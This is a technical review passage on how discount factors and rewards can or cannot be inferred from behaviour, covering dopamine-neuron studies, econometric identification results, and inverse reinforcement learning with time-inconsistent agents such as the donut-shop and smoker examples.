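In a second task, 13 mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed until they received a reward. The average activity of the 90 recorded neurons rose as the reward approached, but many neurons became less active. Differences in the neurons' discount factors can explain this. If the value of the scene grows by 50% per second, a neuron with γ = 0.8 per second registers an improvement (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), while one with γ = 0.5 registers a loss (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). The estimated discount factors averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

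Masset and colleagues recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks. These neurons' estimated discount factors in the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a stable property of the cell. Measurement noise alone would not produce such a correlation, although it may contribute to the spread of estimates within each task.

A set of neurons like this carries more information than a single value. Suppose a reward of 1 is two steps away. Its value is 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and 0.36 at γ = 0.6. The ratio of these values is 2.25, or (0.9/0.6)², so the delay must be two steps, and dividing 0.81 by 0.9² gives the size of the reward. A learner that knows the delay and the size can apply any discount function. Masset and colleagues recovered the approximate delays from the activity of the mouse neurons in a similar way.

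*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), published in the same issue of *Nature*, proposes that dopamine neurons together represent how likely rewards of different sizes are at different delays. Sousa and colleagues used odours that predicted different reward amounts or delays, and identified 43 dopamine neurons in six mice by their response to light. They also argue that such a map would help an animal forage, but their evidence for this comes from simulations.

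Studies of other species also point to several time horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats discount the future at different rates in different parts of the striatum, a region that receives input from dopamine neurons. In monkeys, *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one dopamine neuron best fitted by γ = 0.66 and another that seemed to respond only to immediate rewards (γ = 0). Masset and colleagues found no relation between a neuron's position and its discount factor, but they recorded from few neurons far from the midline.

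These findings could explain hyperbolic behaviour without requiring any neuron to discount hyperbolically. For example, three neurons might have discount factors of 0.35, 0.56 and 0.77 per second, which are the average from the odour task and one standard deviation on either side. If all three count equally, their combined value falls by 44% over the first second of delay but by only 24% over the tenth second. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, like the average of two exponentials that best described the rats' choices in Kane and colleagues' experiments.

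The experiments by Masset and colleagues do not show that the neurons produce hyperbolic choices, because the mice never chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The only behavioural measure of discounting was how much the mice licked in anticipation of the water, and it did not correlate with the discount factors of their neurons in either task. How the brain weights the neurons when it makes a decision is also unknown. If it relied mainly on neurons with similar discount factors, the animal's choices would look nearly exponential.

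## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about rewards and discounting

Suppose someone takes a reward now instead of a different reward five steps later. She may be impatient, or she may not value the later reward much. If she discounts exponentially and values the later reward twice as highly as the earlier one, her discount factor γ must be below about 0.87, because 0.87^5 is about 0.5. If she values it only 1.1 times as highly, her γ could be as high as 0.98. If she values it less than the earlier one, she might not discount at all.

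Watching her make the same choice a thousand times does not help, because the same explanations fit every repetition. Econometricians call this a problem of identification, which Rawat explains as the question of whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that fit equally well.

### Varying the delay

Changing the delay while keeping the two rewards fixed cannot determine both the discount factor and the ratio of the rewards. Suppose she waits for the later reward when the delay is under five steps and takes the earlier one when it is longer. If she always picks the better option, the two must be worth the same to her at five steps, so γ^5 times the ratio of the later reward to the earlier one equals 1. A ratio of 2 with γ ≈ 0.87 and a ratio of 4 with γ ≈ 0.76 both satisfy this. Testing more delays would not distinguish them, because both predict the same choice at every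 delay.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the log-odds of waiting (the logarithm of the probability of waiting divided by the probability of not waiting) are

α(r_later γ^t − r_sooner),

where t is the delay. Suppose she waits with the following frequencies.

| Delay in steps | Waits | Log-odds of waiting | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
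| 5 | 59% | 0.36 | |
| 10 | 35% | −0.61 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 24% | −1.18 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 18% | −1.51 | 0.34 |

The earlier reward contributes the same amount to every row, so it does not affect the falls. Each fall is about 0.59 times the one before. This ratio is γ^5, so γ is 0.9. Substituting this into the formula shows that she values the later reward twice as highly as the earlier one. The observer does not need to know α in advance.

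The fourth delay also lets us test whether she discounts exponentially. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.1, the second fall would be 0.60 times the first and the third 0.67 times the second. The test needs a lot of data, because even with 100 choices at each delay, the standard error of each fall is about 0.3, nearly as large as the last fall.

### Why a record of choices can fit every γ

Economists analyse longer series of decisions with dynamic discrete choice models. In each period, a person observes the current state and picks one of a few options. Her utility from each option includes a random part that she knows but the researcher does not. If this part has the distribution usually assumed, her choice probabilities have the Boltzmann-rational form, even though she makes no mistakes.

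The researcher picks one option as a reference and sets its utility to zero in every state. For any other option a in state x, the model then implies

ln[ P(a | x) / P(reference | x) ] = u(a, x) + γD(a, x),

where u is the immediate utility and D is the difference between the two options in the expected value of the next state. For any γ the researcher cares to try, she can calculate D from the observed choices and transitions. Subtracting γD from the left side gives a utility u that fits the data perfectly. With ten states and three options, for example, the data provide 20 log-odds, and there are 20 unknown utilities, so nothing is left over to determine γ.

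In *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring and Daljord (2018) trace this result to John Rust in 1994 and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. They note that researchers usually respond by fixing γ at a plausible value such as 0.95. The estimated utilities then depend on that guess, and a wrong guess does not worsen the fit.

The result does not depend on random choice. For any γ below 1, Pitis's "optimizing MDP" has a reward function that makes a given best policy optimal. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour and knows nothing about the rewards therefore can't rule out any γ.

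### Restrictions that help

To learn γ, the researcher needs something that changes a person's future without changing their current utility. The delay experiment works because the two rewards stay the same while the wait changes. Outside the laboratory, the researcher has to find such variation and argue that it does not affect current utility. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction.

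Magnac and Thesmar proposed an assumption that leads to a simple equation for the discount factor γ. They compare two sequences of choices. One starts with option a and the other with the reference option, and both continue with the reference option next and the best options after that. The assumption is that the difference in value between these sequences is the same in two states. The difference then cancels when the researcher compares the log-odds of option a in those states, which leaves an equation that is linear in γ and normally has one solution. But the difference depends on future utilities and on γ, so it is hard to say when the assumption holds.

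Abbring and Daljord instead assume that some option has the same immediate utility in two states. One of their examples comes from a study of American drug insurance by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then all of the costs up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead starts to cut back as her total spending nears $2,510, while one who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching it. If a drug does a patient as much good when total spending is $1,000 as when it is $2,400, a difference in how often she buys it at these two levels is evidence about her γ.

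However, the restriction does not always determine a single γ. Abbring and Daljord construct an example with three states and two options in which γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit exactly. Their effective horizons are 1.5 and 20 steps. The size of a person's response depends on how much she cares about the future and on how much the future differs between the two states, and that difference also depends on γ. A low γ with a large difference can therefore produce the same response as a high γ with a small one. Magnac and Thesmar's assumption, applied to the same data, gives γ = 0.31.

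Abbring and Daljord prove that only finitely many discount factors can fit the observed behaviour, apart from values very close to 1. They also identify cases where only one discount factor fits, including problems of deciding when to stop and problems where one action resets the state, such as replacing a worn machine. After a replacement, earlier choices no longer matter, so the equation for γ becomes linear again.

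Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. It would otherwise fit any data, but the restrictions may rule out every γ. The researcher still has to know how the random part of utility is distributed. Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showed that if almost any distribution is allowed, the data are again compatible with every γ from 0 to 1. The delay experiment also requires knowing the distribution, because its calculation relied on the Boltzmann-rational form.

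### Separating β from δ

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has two parameters, β and δ, so estimating it requires more evidence. In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang proposed using exclusion restrictions to estimate both parameters and a person's degree of naivety together, and applied the method to women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord later argued that Fang and Wang's main theorem implies nothing about whether the data identify their model, and that its proof is wrong and incomplete.

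This criticism does not show that the estimates are wrong. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) repeat the criticism but think the data may identify Fang and Wang's model. Their own proof covers only sophisticated people.

Suppose a person makes decisions in three periods. In the second period, she gives the third a weight of βδ. If some option has the same immediate utility in two states, her choices in the second period reveal the product βδ, but not β or δ separately. In the first period, she gives the third a weight of βδ². With a second restriction, on utilities in the first period, a researcher can therefore work out δ and then β.

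With more periods, several pairs of β and δ can satisfy two restrictions. If the problem lasts T periods and the restrictions apply in periods t₁ and t₂, at most (T − t₁)(T − t₂) pairs can satisfy both, apart from exceptional cases. For ten periods and restrictions in the first two, the limit is 72, although many of the solutions may lie outside the permitted range.

The greater difficulty is estimating β and δ precisely. In simulations of the three-period problem, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βδ well, but not β and δ separately. For example, a person with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 gives the next period a weight of 0.665, and a person with β = 0.74 and δ = 0.9 gives it 0.666. Their weights two periods ahead differ by only about 5%, so their choices are almost the same, even though the first person is more present-biased and the second is less patient in the long run.

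Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for preference reversals or a demand for commitment. Paying only to restrict one's own later choices is direct evidence of present bias, although the commitment test misses naive people.

### Estimating γ in machine learning

Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, in *What is your discount factor?*, study a much easier problem, in which the observer knows all the rewards and the agent's complete policy, and that policy is optimal. Even then, the behaviour reveals only a range for γ, because small changes in γ usually leave the best policy unchanged. In the corridor, a robot that walks could have any γ above 0.933.

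Their method uses Richard Smallwood's theorem that, as γ rises from 0 to 1, the best policy changes at only finitely many points, and the policies on either side of each point differ in a single state. The observer can therefore compare the agent's policy with each policy that differs from it in one state, and find the values of γ at which the two are equally good. These values divide the range of γ into intervals, and the observer can then check in which of them the agent's policy is optimal. There may be more than one such interval.

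In an example with four states and two actions, the best policy changes at γ = 0.38 and γ = 0.91. An agent that follows the middle policy could have an effective horizon anywhere from 1.6 to 11 steps. Such ranges widen if the observer allows for some error. The third policy, for example, is optimal only above 0.91 but close to optimal for every γ above 0.09.

When the rewards are also unknown, the observer needs an assumption that constrains them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) assumes that several experts share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Each extra expert adds a whole policy as evidence and only one more unknown, the expert's discount factor. The paper reports that the data identify both the rewards and the discount factors in many applications. In its medical example, a doctor who withdraws treatment more aggressively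 gives more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition. But doctors may also disagree about how bad a relapse is, and a method that assumes a shared reward function would attribute this disagreement to different discount factors.

Some estimates of γ are not meant to describe the expert. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes learning the reward function and the discount factor together because this makes the learned reward more accurate. With few demonstrations, a long horizon leads to overfitting, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the γ that gives the most accurate reward is weak evidence of how patient the expert is.

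### Why a wrong γ corrupts a learned reward

Now suppose the observer knows γ and wants to learn the rewards. In a known environment, the choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent determine the reward function only up to potential shaping. The observer can choose any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with zero for the end of the task, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to every reward. Along any run that starts in s₀, the additions contribute

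Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀)

to the return. All the other terms cancel, because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the same for every action in s₀, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

The cancellation depends on γ. If someone uses the same rewards with a different discount factor γ′, the additions contribute

Σ γ′^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ − γ′) Σ γ′^t Φ(s_{t+1}).

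The last term comes from writing γ as γ′ + (γ − γ′). It depends on which states the agent visits, so it can change which policy is best.

For example, suppose the corridor robot has γ = 0.95, and let Φ be 30 in room 5 and zero elsewhere. The robot receives an extra 28.5 for entering room 5 and loses 30 on leaving it. These changes cancel out when discounted at γ = 0.95, so an observer cannot distinguish the new rewards from the true ones. But if she uses them to plan for an owner with γ′ = 0.99, the value of walking falls from 1.81 to 0.66. The robot then takes the reward of 1, although the owner would want it to walk.

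The closer the two discount factors are, the larger the potential needed to mislead her. At γ′ = 0.99, the potential in room 5 must exceed 21. At γ′ = 0.951, it must exceed about 257, in a task where the true rewards are 1 and 2. Any difference between γ and γ′ can therefore cause a mistake in principle, but a small difference does so only with implausible rewards.

### Assuming the wrong discount function

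The observer may also assume the wrong γ. In the earlier corridor example, if she assumes 0.99 when the person's γ is 0.95, she estimates the far reward at 1.32 instead of 2, and her model still predicts the person's behaviour in that corridor perfectly. But if the corridor were 30 steps long, the model would predict that the person walks 47% of the time (with α = 5), when the true figure would be about 5%.

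This is an example of misspecification, or assuming a wrong behavioural model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies exactly when each standard model still leads to usable rewards despite being wrong. The formula above implies that the rewards may be unusable if the assumed discount factor γ′ differs at all from the agent's true γ. An algorithm that assumes γ′ cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ by shaping at γ′, and these can have different best policies under γ.

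The problem may be less severe in practice than in theory. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments from 2021 in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the learned rewards, but the errors were smaller when the model was closer to the truth. This is compatible with the theory, because the theory covers every reward function that fits the behaviour, while an experiment measures the error only in the one that a particular algorithm returns.

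### Agents that do not discount exponentially

Skalse and Abate extend this analysis to other discount functions. They define Boltzmann-rational versions of the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents, each using the Q-values that match how it plans.

In each state, the choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the Q-values. Adding the same number to all of them changes nothing, and no other change leaves the probabilities the same. Skalse and Abate therefore prove that two reward functions produce the same naive behaviour exactly when their naive Q-values satisfy

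Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ. The corresponding result holds for sophisticated agents. Every Φ is possible, because one can construct a suitable reward function by working backwards from the end of the task. But there is no simple formula for it, as there is for exponential discounting, because these Q-values do not satisfy a Bellman equation.

In the gym example, the task has five rewards, but an observer can learn only the log-odds of buying at the start and of exercising after buying. Three numbers remain free, one for each state. The table shows the original rewards and an alternative set that fits the same behaviour.

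| Event | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

The alternative reward function adds 20 to the reward for buying and subtracts 40 from the reward for each of the two options that follow. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so at the start a loss of 40 one step away counts as 20 and cancels the gain. After the purchase, both options are worse by 40, so the agent makes the same choice between them as it would under the original function. A naive agent therefore behaves the same way under both reward functions, and so does a sophisticated agent.

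Suppose an adviser wants to find the best plan for this person under consistent discounting at γ = 0.9. With the original rewards, buying the membership and using it is worth 8.9, so the adviser recommends it. With the alternative rewards, the same plan is worth −7.1, so the adviser recommends going home.

Skalse and Abate use the same construction in general. They add x for entering a certain state and subtract x/d(1) for leaving it. The agent that is about to enter it sees no net change. Under exponential discounting, the change is worth

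x(1 − γ/d(1)),

which is zero only if d(1) = γ. Because x can be any number, it can be large enough to make a different policy optimal. Their theorem states that unless d(1)/d(0) = γ, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with γ. This holds in every task of limited length in which the agent's actions affect its chance of reaching at least one state before the end.

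The proof picks the state so that only the decision just before it affects the chance of reaching it. Skalse and Abate also state the theorem for resolute agents, but the construction seems to work for these agents only if that decision comes at the first step. A resolute agent weights both changes by their distance from the start of the task, and with hyperbolic discounting the changes cancel only if the decision comes at that first step.

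Even when d(1) = γ, the problem remains in some tasks. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1/9 and an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 both have d(1) = 0.9, but at two steps the hyperbolic agent's weight is 0.818 and the exponential agent's is 0.81. A companion theorem covers any two discount functions that differ at some delay the task could contain. For each such pair, there is an environment where some rewards fit the behaviour of an agent with the first function but wrongly predict what an agent with the second would do.

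### What the theorems leave open

These results show that a misleading reward function exists, not that every reward function that fits is misleading. In the gym example, the adviser gives the right recommendation with any number below about 11 in place of the 20. How often a real algorithm would return a misleading reward function depends on how it chooses among those that fit, and the theorems do not cover this.

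The theorems also assume that the observer knows nothing about the rewards except what the behaviour reveals. If she knew that going home feels the same with or without a membership, she could reject the alternative in the table. That knowledge would be an exclusion restriction like Abbring and Daljord's. Other explanations would remain, because the person could still dislike exercise less, and enjoy its benefits less, than the original rewards imply.

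The theorems also assume that every task ends within a fixed number of steps, and that the observer sees the agent in only one environment. The exact ambiguity for resolute agents is still unknown. Skalse and Abate leave for later work the case where an algorithm assumes one discount function but the agent uses another.

Any reward function that fits a person's behaviour is enough for a machine to copy that behaviour in the same environment. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses the rewards to predict the person's behaviour in a different environment, or to work out what the person would do if they were more patient.

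### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Observing the same person in several environments can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour in one of them. Skalse and Abate cite work by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that uses this approach for exponential discounting. In the gym example, suppose the membership starts one step after the purchase. For a sophisticated person, who foresees that she will go home, buying is still worth −1 under the original rewards. Under the alternative, the loss of 40 is two steps away and counts for only 13.3, so buying is worth about 5.7. If the delay doesn't make her more likely to buy, the observer can reject the alternative. This assumes that her rewards and discount function stay the same in the new environment.

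A prior, which assigns each reward function a plausibility before any observations, also helps. An observer who expects rewards in the corridor to be around 1 or 2 would give almost no weight to a potential of 257. But if two explanations predict exactly the same behaviour in an environment, data from that environment cannot change their relative probabilities, so it cannot correct a prior that gives the wrong one more weight.

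In the gym example, the observer could also ask the person how they would feel about going home after joining, or offer them a contract with a penalty for not turning up. She could also measure the person's discounting with dated payments and use the result in the behavioural model. However, people discount very differently over seconds and over days, so a rate measured with money may not apply to exercise. Answers to questions are also behaviour, and interpreting them requires assumptions about how people produce them.

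## Inferring the goals of time-inconsistent people

A hypothetical woman smokes every day but wants to quit. Each cigarette gives her 5 units of immediate pleasure and 8 units of later harm, and she discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. She values smoking now at 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 but smoking tomorrow at 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5, so every day she smokes and wants to stop the next day.

If she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, she smokes about 73% of the time when she has the chance. An observer who ignores present bias can reproduce this figure exactly by assuming that a cigarette is worth +1 to her overall. His predictions will be as good as possible, but he will get the sign of the cigarette's value wrong, because the true total is −3.

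He can't attribute her lapses to random mistakes either. With two options, a Boltzmann-rational person picks the worse one less than half the time, however noisy her choices are. If she smokes 73% of the time, the noise model implies she prefers smoking. The two explanations make different predictions only when she decides in advance. Asked today about a cigarette tomorrow, she would accept it about 18% of the time, while the observer's model still predicts 73%.

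In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a smoker like this to show that a model can predict a person's behaviour well but infer her preferences incorrectly. They include time inconsistency in the behavioural model and infer it together with the preferences. This is still unusual, since most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate point out.

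### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues use a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The first branch is slightly closer to the starting point, and the second is beside the shortest path to the café. Alice sets out along this path, turns off shortly before the café and eats at the second branch. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she should have gone to the first branch, and if she still wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the second branch and eats at the café.

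Hyperbolic discounting explains both routes if Alice is naive and Beth is sophisticated. In the model, each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, the café is worth 4 and then 9, and k = 1. The two donut shops are three and four steps from the start, and the café is six steps away by the shortest path and eight by the detour.

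| Option | Value at the start | Value three steps along the shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut shop | 1.30 | |
| Second donut shop | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Café by the shortest path | 1.70 | 2.80 |
| Café by the detour | 1.34 | |

Alice heads for the café because it has the highest value at the start, 1.70. Three steps later she is next to the second donut shop, which is now worth more to her than the café. Beth foresees this change, so she expects the shortest path to end at a donut worth 1.00. Her best option is the detour, which is worth slightly more to her than the nearer donut shop.

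Two equations that refer to each other generate this behaviour. The probability of choosing action a in state s, for a decision t steps away, is

C(a; s, t) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, t)),

and the expected utility of the action is

EU(s, a, t) = U(s, a)/(1 + kt) + E[EU(s′, a′, t + 1)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent expects to take there. A naive agent draws a′ from C(s′, t + 1), so it expects its later self to discount from today's standpoint. A sophisticated agent draws a′ from C(s′, 0), which is how its later self will really choose. When either agent acts, t is 0. At the start, Alice imagines the decision beside the donut shop with t = 3 and compares 1.00 with 1.70, while Beth imagines it with t = 0 and compares 3.00 with 2.80.

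### What a route reveals

To show why these routes are informative, the table varies only the café's later benefit, which was 9, and lists where each kind of person goes, ignoring random mistakes.

| Later benefit of the café | Naive | Sophisticated | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5.8 | Nearer donut shop | Nearer donut shop | Café |
| 5.8 to 8.6 | Sets out for the café, ends at the second donut shop | Nearer donut shop | Café |
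| 8.6 to 10 | Sets out for the café, ends at the second donut shop | Café by the detour | Café |
| Above 10 | Café | Café | Café |

A late change of course shows that Beth valued the café enough to set out for it but not enough to resist the donut. The detour further narrows the range of values the café could have for her, because she would settle for the nearer donut shop if she valued the café less, and could trust herself to walk past the second one if she valued it more. A person who doesn't discount goes to the café in every row, so her route reveals much less.

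People also treat effort as evidence of desire. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), participants read everyday stories about sharing food and inferred that a character wanted a food more if the character ate it, especially if doing so took more effort.

A real observer doesn't know k, or whether the person is naive. Evans and colleagues therefore infer everything at once. They describe a person by her utilities, her beliefs about which restaurants are open, her type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her k and her noise parameter α. If θ stands for all of these, Bayes' rule gives

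P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

The choice equations give the first factor. The second is the prior, which treats the parameters as independent and all values within each parameter's fixed range as equally likely. The program divides each range into a grid and calculates the probability of every combination of parameter values.

The model explains Alice's route either by very noisy choices or by naivety. If she is naive, she values the café more than the donut, but not much more. For Beth's route, a higher utility for the café requires a higher k, because with a high utility and a low k she could have safely taken the direct path. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, she may instead have been heading there. The more strongly she believes it is open, the better a taste for noodles explains her route.

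These inferences don't contradict the proofs that behaviour leaves rewards ambiguous, because the model starts with strong assumptions. It allows only three types of planner, and in most of the examples it treats the two donut shops as equally good. The second assumption works like an exclusion restriction. Without it, a preference for the second shop's donuts could also explain Alice's behaviour.

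In the last example, the model is given three trips by one person, who eats donuts twice and reaches the café once, by Beth's detour. It nevertheless assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, in the sense that the café has the higher total undiscounted utility for her. This probability rises if the prior gives less weight to very noisy choice. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as a mistake, which also makes its predictions of her future choices vague. However, a probability of 0.59 is odds of only about 1.4 to 1, so the three trips cast doubt on her preferring donuts but do not establish that she prefers the café.

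### Comparison with human judges

Alice and Beth are fictional, so nobody can check what they really want. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same routes, assuming that people are good at inferring one another's preferences in familiar situations.

The first experiment had 120 participants in two groups, one for each route. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. They gave lower ratings to explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for donuts or long walks.

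In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the walker was well informed. In their own words, 31 people explained a version of Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. The model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations, although this is a weak test with only four categories. Both favoured false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. The model does so because temptation explains the routes only within a narrow range of utilities, as in the table above.

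The third experiment used the three trips. Of 50 participants, 54% inferred that the walker preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. But the reported 95% margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the true figure could be 50%. If each person answered once, the usual formula gives a margin of about 14 points. Also, 54% is the share of participants who chose the café, while 0.59 is the model's confidence in that answer. If every participant had been 59% sure of the café, all of them should have chosen it, making the share 100%.

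The experiments show that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what she values most. If they did, nearly everyone in the third experiment would have answered "donuts". But the experiments don't show that the participants or the model were right, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to human judgement as the standard.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is more fundamental than choosing the right discount function. They use "planner" to mean the model of how a person turns a reward function into behaviour. If nothing is known about the planner, every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Observing the person in more environments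 does not help, because the planner can be different in each one.

The table applies their argument to the smoker, supposing for simplicity that she smokes at every opportunity.

| Planner | Rewards | Conclusion about smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 5 now, −8 later | She would be better off without it |
| Fully rational | Smoking is good overall | She wants it |
| Always smokes, whatever the rewards | Everything is worth 0 | She doesn't care |
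| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does | She wants whatever she does |
| Present-biased, but picks the worst option | −5 now, 8 later | She would be better off with it |

Preferring the simplest explanation does not distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third and fourth rows come close to this minimum, because a program for them needs only a description of what she does and a few extra instructions. The last row reverses the signs of both the planner and the rewards in the first, which takes only a few instructions, so the two pairs are almost equally simple.

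They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and this information is not in the behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short.

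An observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People routinely judge that others are acting against their own interests, and often agree in these judgments, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

### Assumptions and other evidence

Modest assumptions about human psychology rule out most of the table. If people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, the last row is ruled out. If their behaviour responds to what they want, so is the third. If rewards come from outcomes such as pleasure and illness, rather than from merely having chosen something, so is the fourth.

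The two remaining explanations are present bias and a real liking for cigarettes. The smoker's choices in advance are evidence for present bias only if tomorrow's cigarette has the same pleasures and drawbacks as today's. She could also make the same choices because she likes smoking and dislikes ordering ahead. Experiments in which people put off tedious work when the day comes make present bias the more plausible explanation, although they don't prove it for any particular smoker.

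Another kind of assumption is that biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory. An observer could then derive the planner from the environment in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's.

Evidence about the decision process itself can also help. In their example, another Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want to win money and think that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his manner that his are. If we could see that she decides by calculating the odds from the cards and calling when they favour her, we would conclude that she wants the money. If she decides by judging Bob's confidence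 and calling when she expects to lose, we would conclude that she wants to please him.

For a human, this requires knowing what the relevant brain activity represents. Asking the person is easier, but people's statements about their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions. The observer still has to make assumptions, but can use this evidence to check one assumption against another, which matters most when people disagree about whether a habit is a mistake.

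### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias when inferring a person's goals can be as misleading as assuming no bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

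Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict behaviour from a map and a set of rewards, then searched for the rewards that made its predictions match a demonstrator's behaviour. To avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps. They also assumed either that the rewards are known for some maps or that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the second case, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted it to fit the demonstrator.

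The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14 × 14 grids. The table shows the results for a naive hyperbolic discounter. The first column of figures gives the share of the maximum true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred rewards. The second gives how often the method predicted the demonstrator's actions when the rewards stayed the same but the walls moved.

| Method | Reward earned | Actions predicted |
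|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal demonstrator | 86% | 60% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 74% | 59% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 91% | 59% |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 88% | 62% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 3% | 71% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 25% |

The method that predicted actions best was almost useless for finding out what the demonstrator wanted. It had fitted a planner and rewards that together predicted the actions, but the rewards had little to do with the demonstrator's goals, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The exact planner predicted actions worst but recovered the most useful rewards. Prediction is difficult on these grids because several actions are often equally good, but the table still gives a clear reason not to judge an inferred goal by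 how well it predicts behaviour.

Averaged over all twelve kinds of demonstrator, the planner that was learned using some known rewards earned 90% of the maximum reward, compared with 80% for the network that assumed Boltzmann-rationality and 67% for the one that assumed optimality. But the neural network only approximates a planner. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98% and the learned one 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

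That conclusion depends on how noisy the demonstrator is. For a naive discounter that also chose with Boltzmann noise, the learned planner earned 98.5% and the exact planner 48%. The more serious limitation is the assumption that a person has the same bias across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and people's discount rates vary greatly with the task and time scale.

### When a bias helps the observer

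An agent's bias can make its rewards easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour would, if the observer knows the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) showed this by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time to simulate agents with different biases. For example, an agent might overestimate its control over events or look only a few steps ahead. They then gave a Bayesian observer the correct model of the agent and measured how much probability it assigned to the true rewards.

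In tests on 20 random problems with ten states, seven of eight kinds of deviation from rationality allowed better inference than rational behaviour did, at least at their best setting and with enough data. The exception was a bias in how the agent perceives gains and losses.

This is because a rational agent often does the same thing whatever its exact preferences. In one grid, a rational agent always walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 0 or 1. An agent that looks only five steps ahead takes the nearer reward only if it is worth 1, so its path reveals the reward's value. Beth's detour is informative for the same reason.

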